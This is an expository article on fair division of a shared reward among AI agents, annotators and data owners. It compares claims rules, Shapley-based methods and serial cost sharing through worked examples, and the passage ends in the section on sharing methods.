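# Axioms for dividing an AI system's reward among its contributors

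## What is being divided, and among whom?

Reward division is the task of splitting a team reward, a single number that several contributors earned together, into a share for each of them. A contributor is anyone or anything that receives a share. Economists have worked on this task since 1953, when Lloyd Shapley published a formula for sharing the gains of cooperation. They write down mathematical conditions that a fair division should satisfy, then prove which ways of dividing satisfy them. The same task now arises in artificial intelligence when several AI agents write a program together and receive a single test score, or when hundreds of people label the examples from which one model learns.

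### A planner, a coder and a tester

Take a team of three AI agents. A plans a program, B writes the code, C tests it, and the finished program earns a team reward of 90. Suppose that somebody has also run every smaller team on the same task:

| Who works | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 20 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 90 |

Each number is a coalition value, written v(S), which is the reward that the subset S would earn without the other contributors. A marginal contribution is the change in coalition value when a contributor joins a given subset. C earns nothing alone, but C's marginal contribution is 10 when joining B and 30 when joining A and B together.

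The numbers are invented, but real teams look much like this one. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer to solve short Python exercises in sequence. Only the final program received a score, the fraction of its automatic tests that it passed. Such a score doesn't determine how much credit each agent deserves. In the three-agent case, we know only that x_A + x_B + x_C = 90. This is one equation with three unknowns, and (30, 30, 30) and (90, 0, 0) both satisfy it. Choosing a single answer requires additional information, principles, or both.

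The table supplies more information, but someone has to measure its values. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) interprets v(S) as the reward the team obtains when a default behaviour replaces every agent outside S, which a simulator can measure directly. The choice of default matters because deleting the tester may well give a different value from replacing it with a tester that approves everything.

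Besides agents, contributors can be annotators, who label data or rank a model's answers, or data owners, such as hospitals that pool their records to train a shared model. Data owners are the contributors in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) and *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025). A contributor can also be a component of one model, such as a layer. The meaning of a coalition S's value depends on the kind of contributor. For data owners, it might be the accuracy of a model trained only on the data of S, and for components, the model's performance with everything outside S switched off.

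### What a share is for

A share can serve as a training signal in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and receives rewards, numbers that measure how well it did. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 90 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.9² × 90 = 72.9. The policy and the environment both involve chance, so training aims to raise the expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go. Roughly, the training algorithm makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than usual and less probable if it led to less.

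With one agent, the algorithm has to work out which of the agent's many actions deserve credit. With a team, credit must be split across agents as well as over time, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes. The multi-agent credit assignment problem is to turn one shared reward into a useful signal for each agent. The simplest approach is to give all three agents the full 90, but *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that an agent that does little, or does harm, then learns from the same reward as its partner. If B introduces a bug and C repairs it, training will reinforce both the bug and the repair.

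This problem gets worse as teams grow, because, as Deshmukh and colleagues note, the randomness of an agent's teammates increasingly obscures its own effect on the reward. Zhang (2026) surveys how researchers train teams of language models in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, and cites public figures of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for the Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a run of that length, one message from a critic warning that the plan will fail can decide the outcome, but uniform credit gives it the same weight as routine messages.

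A share can also be a payment to an annotator, a data owner or the firm that owns an agent. Or it can be an explanation of how much each contributor mattered, for someone who wants to understand or audit the system.

These uses have different requirements. Suppose the divider adds 1,000 to A's share in every run, whatever A does. The new share works as well as the old one for training, in principle, because A's actions are still ranked in the same order. But as a payment it costs someone an extra 1,000, and it makes no sense as an explanation of a reward of 90. Requiring the shares to sum to 90 therefore matters much more for payments and explanations than for training. When the contributors have separate owners, payments also affect whether they stay together, since some may prefer to leave and work without the rest. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends one kind of division for testing whether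 such a federation will stay together and another for learning, where it matters more that a division always exists and doesn't change abruptly when the coalition values shift slightly.

### What the divider knows

Economists have built three formal models of division, and they differ in what the divider knows.

In a claims problem, the divider knows only the amount E and a claim c_i for each contributor i, with the claims summing to at least E. No contributor may receive less than zero or more than its claim. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal study of these problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. The standard application is a bankrupt firm that cannot repay all its creditors. For the three agents, E would be 90, and each agent's owner would state what it thinks the agent is due. The model does not include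 how the 90 was produced or whether the claims are justified.

In a cost-sharing or surplus-sharing problem, the divider knows each contributor's input and the production function, which gives the output for any combination of inputs. If the inputs are hours of computing time x_A, x_B and x_C, then F(x_A, x_B, x_C) = 90, and F also gives the reward that would have resulted if B had contributed an hour more or less. Sharing a joint cost is the same problem with the sign reversed. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, reviews this model alongside claims problems and stresses their similarity. If a method's cost shares depend additively on the cost function (the shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares for each), the method corresponds to exactly one method for dividing an amount among claims, so results about one model can carry over to the other.

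In a coalitional game, the divider knows v(S) for every subset S, as in the table above. This is the special case of the production model in which each contributor puts in either one unit or nothing. With n contributors there are 2ⁿ − 1 coalition values, so a team of three has 7 and a team of twenty has 1,048,575. The hundred sub-agents of a Kimi swarm have more than 10³⁰, so anyone who applies this model to a large AI system has to work from estimates.

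### Rules, axioms and characterisations

A rule is a function that takes the data of any division problem in a given class and returns one share per contributor. An axiom is a requirement that a rule must meet in every problem of the class. *Fair Division of Scarce Resources* (Ertemel, 2023) describes the axiomatic method as taking a short list of axioms and working out which rules meet all of them. The result is an impossibility theorem if no rule does, and a characterisation if exactly one rule or one family of rules does.

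Three axioms come up in nearly all of this literature.

Balance requires the shares to sum to the team reward. Many authors call it efficiency, which is confusing because it has nothing to do with waste. Thomson's 2014 survey includes balance in the definition of a rule, whereas Ertemel also states it as a separate axiom. Stating it separately is better for AI systems, where several popular rules violate it.

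Symmetry requires equal contributors to get equal shares. What counts as equal depends on the model. In a claims problem, it means having the same claim. In a coalitional game, contributors i and j are equal if adding either one to any group of the others gives the same value: v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every subset S that contains neither.

The null-contributor axiom requires that a contributor with no effect get no share. In a coalitional game, where v(S) is the value of coalition S, contributor i has no effect if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. The axiom is called "nullity" in economics and "uselessness" in the work on data owners. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which applies it to teams of language models, calls it "dummy".

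All three axioms sound harmless, and symmetry and the null-contributor axiom don't restrict the division in this example, because no two of A, B and C are interchangeable and none is null. C comes closest to being null, since v(C) = 0, but it adds something to every other subset. The two axioms only restrict what a rule does in other cases. If a fourth agent, D, only repeats what the others have written, the null-contributor axiom gives D nothing, while an equal split would give D 22.5.

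Even the null-contributor axiom can cause harm when a share is meant to influence behaviour. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies a creator who can reach the same result by several routes, such as writing software from scratch or building on someone else's library. For example, the creator's own route might be worth 1, all of it due to the creator, and the library route 100, all of it due to the library's author. A rule that looks only at the route taken, and obeys balance and the null-contributor axiom, gives the creator 1 for the first route and 0 for the second. The 0 correctly describes the creator's contribution to the library route, but it leads the creator to choose the route that is worth less.

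Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that the conflict is general, even when credit can depend on the routes not taken and a contributor counts as null only if it adds nothing on any route. No rule with non-negative shares can satisfy balance, the null-contributor axiom and a weak form of additivity while always leading an influential creator to the most valuable route. (Additivity means that the shares for two tasks taken together are the sums of the shares for each.) Without the additivity condition, a rule can meet all the others. For example, an equal split among everyone who could have mattered on some route gives the creator 0.5 for the poor route and 50 for the good one.

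More than one rule satisfies balance, symmetry and the null-contributor axiom, so these axioms do not characterise a single rule. One such rule splits the reward equally among the contributors that are not null. Another is the Shapley value, which averages each contributor's marginal contribution over all orders of joining. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies additivity as well as these three axioms.

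A good characterisation contains no redundant axioms, a requirement that *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (Thomson, 2001) treats as part of the independence of axioms. The standard test is to look for a rule that violates one axiom and satisfies all the others, and to repeat this for each axiom. In the three-agent case, an equal split, (30, 30, 30), satisfies balance and symmetry, but the same rule would give a share to D, which contributes nothing. Suppose instead that the agents join in the fixed order A, B, C, and each receives its marginal contribution on arrival. The shares are then 20, 60 − 20 = 40, and 90 − 60 = 30. They sum to 90 and a null agent would get nothing, but the rule violates symmetry, because if two interchangeable agents earn 10 together and nothing apart, the one that joins later gets all 10.

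To violate balance alone, give each contributor its leave-one-out contribution, the amount by which the reward would fall if that contributor left the full team:

- A: v(ABC) − v(BC) = 90 − 20 = 70
- B: v(ABC) − v(AC) = 90 − 50 = 40
- C: v(ABC) − v(AB) = 90 − 60 = 30

Interchangeable contributors get the same number and null contributors get zero, but the numbers add up to 70 + 40 + 30 = 140, and there is only 90 to share.

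The surplus of 50 comes from counting joint gains more than once. Alone, the three earn 20 + 10 + 0 = 30. Working in pairs, A and B gain 30 over what they earn separately, A and C gain 30, and B and C gain 10, for a total of 70. Individual earnings and pair gains add up to 100, but the full team earns 90, so combining all three brings a loss of 10. Removing any one contributor removes both of that contributor's pair gains and the three-way loss. The sum of the leave-one-out contributions therefore counts each pair gain twice and the three-way loss three times, which gives 30 + 2 × 70 − 3 × 10 = 140.

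Garrido-Merchán works through a milder case, in which three agents earn 14 and their leave-one-out contributions are 6, 6 and 3, a total of 15. Leave-one-out contributions can also total less than the reward. If either of two coders could earn the full 90 alone, and they earn no more than 90 together, then removing either one loses nothing, so both contributions are 0 and none of the reward is assigned.

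The amounts for A, B and C are 70, 40 and 30. They add up to 140, which is more than the 90 available, so they also satisfy the definition of a claims problem with E = 90. Each owner can truthfully say that the team would lose that amount without its agent, but the divider cannot pay all three in full.

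## How can reward be divided when only claims are known?

Contributor i's award is x_i, the claims sum to C, and the reward is E. The planner, the coder and the tester claim 140 in total but have only 90 to divide, so the shortfall C − E is 50. O'Neill's model requires only that the awards sum to E and that each x_i lies between zero and contributor i's claim. Many divisions meet these conditions, including (60, 0, 30), which gives the coder nothing.

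### Five rules

The proportional rule pays every claim at the same rate: x_i = c_i × E/C. Here the rate is 90/140, or about 64%, and the awards are 45, 25.7 and 19.3. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, describe it as the most common rule in practice. Dividing the missing 50 in proportion to the claims, then subtracting each share from its claim, gives the same awards.

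The constrained equal awards rule gives every agent the same amount, except that no agent gets more than its claim: x_i = min{c_i, λ}, where λ is the number that makes the awards sum to E. Malkevitch (2005), in *Resolving Bankruptcy Claims*, pictures each claim as a tank whose capacity equals the claim. The divider pours liquid into all the tanks at the same rate, and when one fills, keeps filling the others. With E = 90, the liquid runs out as C's tank fills, so each agent gets 30. With E = 100, C would still get 30, and A and B would get 35 each.

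The constrained equal losses rule subtracts the same loss λ from every contributor's claim, except that no award falls below zero: x_i = max{0, c_i − λ}. Each of the three agents loses 50/3, or 16.7, which leaves A with 53.3, B with 23.3 and C with 13.3. The floor at zero matters when E is small. If the program had earned only 30 with the same claims, the total loss would be 110. An equal loss of 36.7 is more than C's whole claim, so C gets nothing, and A and B lose 40 each. B's whole claim is 40, so B also gets nothing, and A gets all 30.

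The Talmud rule uses equal awards for the first half of every claim and equal losses for the second half. If E ≤ C/2, then x_i = min{c_i/2, λ}, and otherwise x_i = max{c_i/2, c_i − λ}. In the example:

1. The half-claims are 35, 20 and 15, which sum to 70. There is enough to pay them all, and 20 remains.
2. The unpaid halves are again 35, 20 and 15, and the divider must split the remaining 20 so that losses are as equal as possible. C gets nothing more, because even a total loss of its second half is only 15. A and B lose 17.5 each, so they get 17.5 and 2.5.
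3. The awards are 35 + 17.5 = 52.5, 20 + 2.5 = 22.5, and 15.

The name comes from a case in the Babylonian Talmud in which three widows claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate. When the estate is 200, they receive 50, 75 and 75. This division puzzled scholars for nearly two thousand years, until the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the pattern in 1985.

The random arrival rule imagines that the contributors queue up in a random order and that each collects its full claim until the money runs out. The award is the average over all orders:

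| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Average | 48.3 | 23.3 | 18.3 |

Three contributors can be ordered in 6 ways, but twenty can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Shortcuts don't fully solve this problem. According to Thomson's survey, Haris Aziz showed in 2013 that computing the rule exactly is, in general, at least as hard as the hardest counting problems. The other four rules need little more than sorting the claims.

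| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Proportional | 45 | 25.7 | 19.3 |
| Equal awards | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal losses | 53.3 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| Talmud | 52.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Random arrival | 48.3 | 23.3 | 18.3 |

For the same claims and the same reward, C receives more than twice as much under equal awards as under equal losses. Anyone who uses this model for AI credit needs a reason to prefer one rule, and the axioms are meant to provide it.

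### What the axioms require of AI credit

All five rules satisfy three axioms. Endowment monotonicity requires that nobody's award falls if E rises while the claims stay the same. Claims monotonicity requires that a contributor's award doesn't fall if its claim rises and nothing else changes. Order preservation requires that a contributor with a larger claim receives at least as much, and also loses at least as much, as one with a smaller claim.

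Without endowment monotonicity, a contributor could gain from a worse team result, so the axiom is desirable when shares serve as payments or training signals. But its protection is limited because it assumes fixed claims, and leave-one-out claims rarely stay the same when the reward changes. Suppose that A's plans become so detailed that A and C can nearly manage without B. The value of A and C together rises from 50 to 80, the full team's reward rises from 90 to 96, and the other pairs earn what they did before. The claims of A, B and C become 76, 16 and 36, and the proportional rule now awards them 57, 12 and 27. B's share falls from 25.7 to 12 without violating any axiom, even though the team does better.

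Claims monotonicity lets a contributor demonstrate a larger contribution without losing credit. But if contributors report their own claims, it also removes any penalty for exaggerating. Zumer and colleagues focus their paper on this conflict.

Order preservation is useful in explanations, where a reader would find it odd if the agent with the larger claim received less. It matters little in training, because the algorithm compares each agent's actions only with that agent's other actions, so it makes no difference whether the planner's share is above or below the coder's. The order is also only as reliable as the claims. For example, if two agents can each do the whole job, both have leave-one-out contributions of zero and rank below a third agent that adds only a little.

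The remaining axioms separate the rules:

| Axiom | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud | Random arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable lower bound | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Claims truncation invariance | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Composition up and down | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Self-duality | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Lower bounds guarantee each contributor a minimum. The weakest is the minimal right, which is what remains of E after all the others receive their full claims. A's minimal right is 90 − 40 − 30 = 20, and B and C have none. Every rule respects minimal rights, because no other contributor can receive more than its claim. The reasonable lower bound is stronger. With n contributors, it guarantees each at least 1/n of its claim, or 1/n of E if the claim is larger than E. When E = 30 and the claims are 70, 40 and 30, each contributor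 must get at least 10. Equal losses violates this bound because it awards (30, 0, 0).

A minimum of this kind keeps small contributors in the system. An agent whose share is zero whatever it does gets no training signal, and a data owner who is never paid may leave. But the minimum also rewards contributors whose small positive claims come from measurement noise. *Some game theoretic marketing attribution models* (Molina, Tejada and Weiss, 2020) recommends the equal losses rule for dividing sales among advertising channels because it drops weak channels and concentrates credit on the strong ones.

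Claims truncation invariance requires that any part of a claim above the total reward E has no effect on the division. Nobody can have earned more than the whole reward, so an agent that claims 500 when the reward is 90 should receive no more than one that claims 90. Agents therefore gain nothing by raising their claims beyond E. But truncation can also erase real differences. If an agreement entitles one data owner to 200 and another to 100, and only 100 is available, truncation treats their claims as equal.

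The two composition axioms apply when the amount to be divided changes after a division. Composition up requires that dividing the reward in two parts, with each claim reduced by what its owner received from the first part, gives the same result as dividing the total at once. Composition down applies when the reward turns out smaller than expected. It requires that dividing the smaller reward gives the same result whether the divider uses the original claims or treats the awards announced for the larger amount as the claims.

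Both properties would be convenient for a program whose test results arrive in batches. The Talmud rule has neither, so an agent's total can depend on how the payments are batched. If the first 70 arrives alone, the agents receive 35, 20 and 15, which leaves them with remaining claims of the same amounts. The rule then splits the next 20 equally, 6.7 each, for totals of 41.7, 26.7 and 21.7. A single payment of 90 would have given them 52.5, 22.5 and 15. A would therefore prefer to wait for all the results, while C would want the first batch settled immediately. However, composition treats a claim as a debt that earlier payments reduce. A leave-one-out contribution isn't a debt and should be measured again when new test results arrive.

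The dual of a rule divides the shortfall C − E as the original rule would divide that amount of money, then subtracts each share from the corresponding claim. The equal-awards and equal-losses rules are duals of each other. A self-dual rule is its own dual, so when claims total 140, sharing 90 and allocating a loss of 50 give the same awards.

This even-handedness makes sense in a bankruptcy, where creditors really are short by 50. In the AI team, nobody has lost anything, and the 50 arises only because leave-one-out contributions count joint gains more than once. There is therefore less reason to share it out fairly, which weakens the case for the Talmud rule and, even more, for equal losses.

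### What singles out a rule

Thomson's survey collects dozens of characterisations. One of the simplest, which goes back to Youngsub Chun in 1988, is that the proportional rule is the only rule that satisfies endowment additivity. This axiom requires that if E arrives in two instalments and the divider applies the original claims to each, every claimant's two awards add up to what they would get if E were divided all at once.

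To prove this, suppose the claims are fixed and let f_i(E) be contributor i's award when the amount is E. By additivity, splitting E into m equal instalments gives f_i(E/m) = f_i(E)/m, so f_i(qE) = q f_i(E) for every rational fraction q. Awards are never negative, so adding an instalment never lowers f_i, and the result extends to all amounts. Hence f_i(E) = k_i E for some constant k_i. If E = C, the awards must sum to C without any award exceeding its claim, which is only possible if everyone gets their full claim. So k_i C = c_i, and f_i(E) = c_i × E/C.

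If an operator scores a program on separate batches of tests and divides the reward for each batch using the same fixed claims, only the proportional rule keeps each contributor's total from depending on how the tests are batched. This result does not assume symmetry.

Conditional full compensation strongly protects small claims. It requires that contributor i receive its full claim, c_i, if the amount would be enough to pay everyone after each larger claim had been cut to c_i. The tester, C, qualifies because cutting the claims of A and B to 30 brings the total to exactly 90, the amount available. Carmen Herrero and Antonio Villar proved in 2002 that equal awards is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and composition down. For AI credit, the result is a reason for caution as much as a recommendation, because C is paid in full while A, whose removal would do the most damage, gets 43%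 of its claim.

For two contributors, the Talmud rule is the same as concede-and-divide, which gives each the part of E that the other doesn't claim and splits the rest equally. If one person claims a whole garment and another claims half, the first gets the uncontested half plus a quarter, and the second gets a quarter. Juan Moreno-Ternero and Villar showed in 2004 that concede-and-divide is the only self-dual rule for two contributors that satisfies the reasonable lower bound. The Talmud rule is its only consistent extension to larger groups, meaning that when some contributors leave with their awards, the others' awards don't change. Random arrival is also self-dual and satisfies the reasonable lower bound, so of these three axioms, only consistency distinguishes it from the Talmud rule.

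### Credit over repeated rounds

A team of agents usually works on many tasks, and a contributor that received less than it claimed on one may deserve more on the next. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Historical claims problems*, extend any claims rule to this setting in three steps. They first add each contributor's shortfalls from past tasks to its present claim. They then apply the chosen rule to these adjusted claims. Finally, they cap each award at the present claim and raise the other awards by an equal amount, subject to the same cap, until the awards add up to E.

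Suppose the three agents face the same problem twice, and the first round used equal awards. Each received 30, which left A short by 40 and B by 10. Adding these shortfalls to their claims gives history-adjusted claims of 110, 50 and 30 for the second round. Under equal losses, the awards would be 75, 15 and 0. But A's present claim is only 70, so the extra 5 is split equally between B and C, and the second-round awards are 70, 17.5 and 2.5.

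Over the two rounds, the agents' total losses are 40, 32.5 and 27.5. If the second round had ignored the first, they would have been 56.7, 26.7 and 16.7, so taking the first round into account brought the losses much closer together.

The extension preserves some properties of the original rule, including order preservation, endowment monotonicity and the reasonable lower bound. It doesn't always preserve composition, self-duality or consistency. Claims monotonicity can also fail, as in an example from Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues where a contributor raises its claim from 1 to 3 and its award drops from 0.5 to 0. The example extends a specially constructed rule that changes the order of priority when claims become large, so it doesn't show that the proportional or Talmud rule would behave this way.

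The extension is the only one that satisfies two axioms about the final adjustment, which is the difference between what a contributor gets and what the rule awarded on the history-adjusted claims. The first axiom is that all contributors who end up below their present claims have the same adjustment. The second is that a contributor lifted to its full claim can't have a larger adjustment than those who remain below theirs.

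Carrying unpaid credit forward is natural for payments to data owners but less suitable for training. In the second round, A receives 70 instead of the 53.3 that equal losses would give without history, even though A has done nothing different. If the algorithm doesn't correct for this, it will reinforce whatever A happened to do in that round. Old shortages can also come to affect the division more than new claims do. In this example, unpaid claims grow by 50 per round, so after ten rounds they reach 500, against new claims of 140.

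### Is agent credit a claims problem?

The model takes claims as given, so someone has to decide what each agent's claim is. Gallo and Klaus (2024, *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems*) suggest that researchers' claims on a grant could reflect past performance, productivity or estimated costs. An AI agent's claim could likewise be based on, for example, its computing time, its own statement of what it contributed, the reward it could earn alone, or its leave-one-out contribution.

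Computing time is easy to record, but it isn't in the same unit as the reward. Suppose A, B and C used 70,000, 40,000 and 30,000 tokens (the chunks of text that language models process), and the team reward is still 90. Equal awards, the Talmud rule and random arrival now all give 30 each, because every claim is far larger than the reward. Equal losses gives A all 90. Only the proportional rule doesn't depend on the unit, so it still gives 45, 25.7 and 19.3. Anyone using time or tokens as claims should use the proportional rule or first agree on an exchange rate.

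Claims based on effort can differ greatly from claims based on results. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) compares six ways of dividing the joint gain of a team of databases and computational methods, including shares weighted by computing cost, by its inverse, and by what each member gains alone. Switching from equal shares to another rule changed a member's contribution by up to 0.27 on the study's scale, while changing the material structures in the test changed it by at most 0.043. Two members still ranked in the top three, or tied for third, under all six rules, so the ranking of the best contributors may be fairly robust even when the amounts aren't. The paper also notes that dividing the team gain in proportion to solo gains ignores interactions between members.

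An agent's own statement can be in the right unit, but it is useful only if it is true. Leave-one-out contributions don't depend on trust, and they require few evaluations. A team of twenty needs 21, one for the full team and one with each member removed, instead of more than a million for a complete table.

For the three-agent team, this shorter list loses little information. The claims imply a coalitional game in which a subset S is guaranteed whatever remains after everyone outside S has received their full claim: w(S) = max{0, E − the claims of those outside S}. Random arrival is the Shapley value of this game. With claims of 70, 40 and 30, w matches the real table of coalition values except that it gives B alone 0 instead of 10. The entries for teams missing one member always match, as long as no coalition value is negative, because E minus i's leave-one-out contribution is what the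 others earn without i. For smaller subsets, the claims model assumes that the loss from removing several members equals the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. That assumption works well here, but a larger team has many more subsets for which it can fail.

Redundancy is a more basic problem. Suppose A and B each earn 10 alone and earn 12 together. Each has a leave-one-out contribution of 2, so the claims sum to only 4 of the 12 available. Zumer and colleagues follow the usual convention that every rule meets all claims in full when the reward can cover them. All five rules therefore give the same result here and leave 8 of the reward unassigned.

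For two contributors, the leave-one-out claims sum to 2v(AB) − v(A) − v(B), which is at least v(AB) only if the two earn at least as much together as they do separately. In larger teams, too, the total depends on whether members complement or duplicate each other. If members join one at a time, in any order, their marginal contributions sum to the team reward. A member's leave-one-out contribution is what it adds by joining last. If each member contributes less the later it joins, this is its smallest possible marginal contribution, so the claims can't sum to more than the reward. A claims problem therefore arises when members become more valuable as the team grows, as A, B and C do, but not when they act as backups for one another.

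Solo earnings have the opposite weakness. In the redundant pair, they sum to 20, more than the reward of 12, and each agent could be awarded 6. But for the planner, coder and tester, they sum to only 30 against a reward of 90, so neither measure produces a shortage in every team.

Even when the claims add up to more than the reward, the problem differs from a bankruptcy. *Allocation under unknown overlaps* (Abraham and Avraham-Re'em, 2026) distinguishes debts, which can all be valid at once, from claims that may cover the same part of a resource, and places credit attribution in the second group. In an advertising example from Molina and colleagues, channel 1 alone reached buyers worth 20, channels 1 and 3 reached buyers worth 40, channels 2 and 3 reached buyers worth 10, and all three reached buyers worth 30. If each channel claims every sale it touched, the claims are 90, 40 and 80 on a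 total of 100. Equal losses awards 53.3, 3.3 and 43.3, and the proportional rule awards 42.9, 19.0 and 38.1. Splitting each sale equally among the channels that reached the buyer gives 50, 15 and 35. Neither rule can recover this division from the three claims, which leave out the overlaps.

Molina and colleagues also show that several axioms lose their meaning for such claims. A channel can't have touched more sales than were made, so no claim exceeds E. But composition, consistency and self-duality compare a problem with others in which a claim may exceed E. Leave-one-out claims can't exceed E either if no coalition has a negative value. For example, the dual of the three-agent problem divides 50 among claims of 70, 40 and 30, but removing one agent can't reduce a reward of 50 by 70. Characterisations that rely on these axioms therefore don't carry over automatically, and Molina and colleagues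 conclude that the proportional and equal losses rules need new characterisations for attribution.

Claims rules have nevertheless been used to set payments in machine learning. *Using the Nucleolus for Incentive Allocation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2023) considers organisations that hold different information about the same people and train a joint model without exchanging raw data. One of them, the active party, holds the labels the model learns to predict. The amount to be divided, E, is the joint model's improvement over a model the active party trains alone. Each other party's claim is the improvement when it alone joins the active party. On a spam-filtering dataset, E was 147 and the three claims were 106, 52 and 99. The Talmud rule awarded 64, 26 and 57, which Khan and colleagues convert into shares of a fixed budget.

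Both kinds of misfit also appeared in their tests. On a heart-disease dataset, the claims summed to less than E, so part of the improvement went to nobody. On the spam data, they added a fourth party with an exact copy of the third party's data. E stayed at 147, but the two identical parties received 40.3 each, or 80.7 between them, where the original had received 57. The first party's award fell from 64 to 40.3, although its data were as useful as before. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out interactions among the parties that join the active one. They accept this for speed and privacy, since the method avoids training a model for every subset.

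No published learning algorithm appears to use a claims rule to compute a training signal. Methods for training teams of language models tend to start from coalition values. For example, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* proposes replaying a recorded run up to a removed agent's first turn, letting the remaining agents continue from there, and computing Shapley values from the results. A developer who can rerun the team this way can measure directly what each subset earns, and has little reason to reduce those measurements to one claim per agent.

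## How can it be divided by the amount each contributor puts in?

A claims rule doesn't depend on how the team earned its reward. The surplus-sharing model represents this with a production function F, which gives the reward for any combination of the amounts q_i that the agents supply. Most of the literature is about sharing a cost instead, so q_i is the quantity agent i orders and F gives the total cost.

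Suppose three annotators supply 100, 200 and 600 labels for one training set. The labels are equally good, so the reward depends only on their total number, Q. If the reward is F(Q) = √Q, the reward for all 900 labels is 30. Each additional label adds less than the one before, so the first 100 labels add 10 and the last 100 add only 1.72.

### Four methods

Economists usually call a rule for this model a "method". Average sharing gives the same reward for every unit, so contributor i receives x_i = q_i × F(Q)/Q. The annotators receive 30/900 per label, which gives them 3.33, 6.67 and 20.

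Serial sharing, which Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed in *Serial Cost Sharing*, starts from the smallest supplier:

1. If everyone had supplied 100 labels, the 300 labels would be worth 17.32. Each annotator gets a third of that, 5.77, and the first annotator gets nothing more.
2. If the other two had supplied 200 each, the total would be 500 labels, worth 22.36. They split the increase of 5.04, which brings each of them to 8.29, and the second annotator stops there.
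3. The third annotator alone gets the remaining increase of 7.64, for a total of 15.93.

In general, number the n contributors from smallest to largest contribution, and let r_k be the total if nobody had supplied more than contributor k, with r_0 = 0. Contributor i receives the sum of [F(r_k) − F(r_{k−1})]/(n − k + 1) from k = 1 to i.

The Shapley-Shubik method gives each contributor its Shapley value, treating everything a contributor supplies as arriving at once. The first annotator adds 10 when arriving before the others, 3.18 after only the second annotator, 1.96 after only the third, and 1.72 after both. This annotator arrives first in two of the six possible orders and last in two, so the average over the six orders is (2 × 10 + 3.18 + 1.96 + 2 × 1.72)/6 = 4.76, which is the annotator's share. The other two annotators get 7.75 and 17.49.

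Aumann-Shapley pricing applies the same idea to units instead of suppliers. As *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* explains, it treats each unit of each good as a separate player, computes the Shapley value, and gives each agent the sum of its units' values. The 900 labels are interchangeable, so each earns 1/30, the same as under average sharing.

The two methods differ only when the inputs are of different kinds. With inputs that can vary continuously, Aumann-Shapley pricing gives

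x_i = q_i × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂q_i (tq) dt.

The formula scales all inputs up together from zero and pays each contributor the marginal value of its input along the way. Suppose one firm supplies x = 100 labels, another supplies y = 16 hours of computing time, and F = x^(1/2) × y^(1/4) = 10 × 2 = 20. The exponent on labels is twice the exponent on computing time, so the label firm earns twice as much at every stage and ends with 13.33, while the computing firm ends with 6.67. Shapley-Shubik gives each firm 10, because neither input produces anything alone. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining neural networks, uses the same integral as the formula.

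### Why serial sharing protects small suppliers

Suppose the third annotator supplies 2,200 labels instead of 600, which raises the total to 2,500 and the reward to 50. Under average sharing, the first annotator's share drops from 3.33 to 2, although it does the same work and the team earns more. Its share drops from 4.76 to 4.38 under Shapley-Shubik and stays at 5.77 under serial sharing.

This property, called independence of larger demands, means that a contributor's share doesn't depend on how much larger contributors supply. Téjédo and Truchon (2001) note in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts* that serial sharing is the only method that satisfies both this axiom and equal treatment of equals. The proof follows the three steps above. If all three annotators supplied 100 labels, equal treatment would give each F(300)/3. Raising the two larger supplies to their actual levels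 can't change the first annotator's share, so it is still F(300)/3. The same argument with supplies of 100, 200 and 200 determines the second share, and the third annotator gets the rest.

This protection means that equally good labels earn different rates. The first annotator earns 0.058 per label and the third earns 0.027. Anyone who thinks identical work deserves identical pay should prefer average sharing. Serial sharing makes more sense to someone who thinks a small supplier shouldn't earn less because a large one has used up the early part of the curve, where labels add the most value.

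Serial sharing also protects small suppliers only when returns diminish. Suppose the first 300 labels are worthless and each later label is worth 1, so F(z) = max{0, z − 300} and the reward is 600. Serial sharing now gives 0, 100 and 500, while average sharing gives 66.7, 133.3 and 400. The first annotator gets nothing under serial sharing, even though removing its labels would reduce the team's reward by 100.

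### How claims rules become sharing methods

Each of the five claims rules produces a sharing method. The method treats the annotators' supplies as claims on the 900 labels, which are imagined as arriving one at a time. The claims rule determines which annotator gets credit for each label, and that annotator receives what the label adds to the reward. The equal awards rule produces the three steps of serial sharing. All three annotators split the first 300 labels equally, the second and third split the next 200, and the third gets the last 400.

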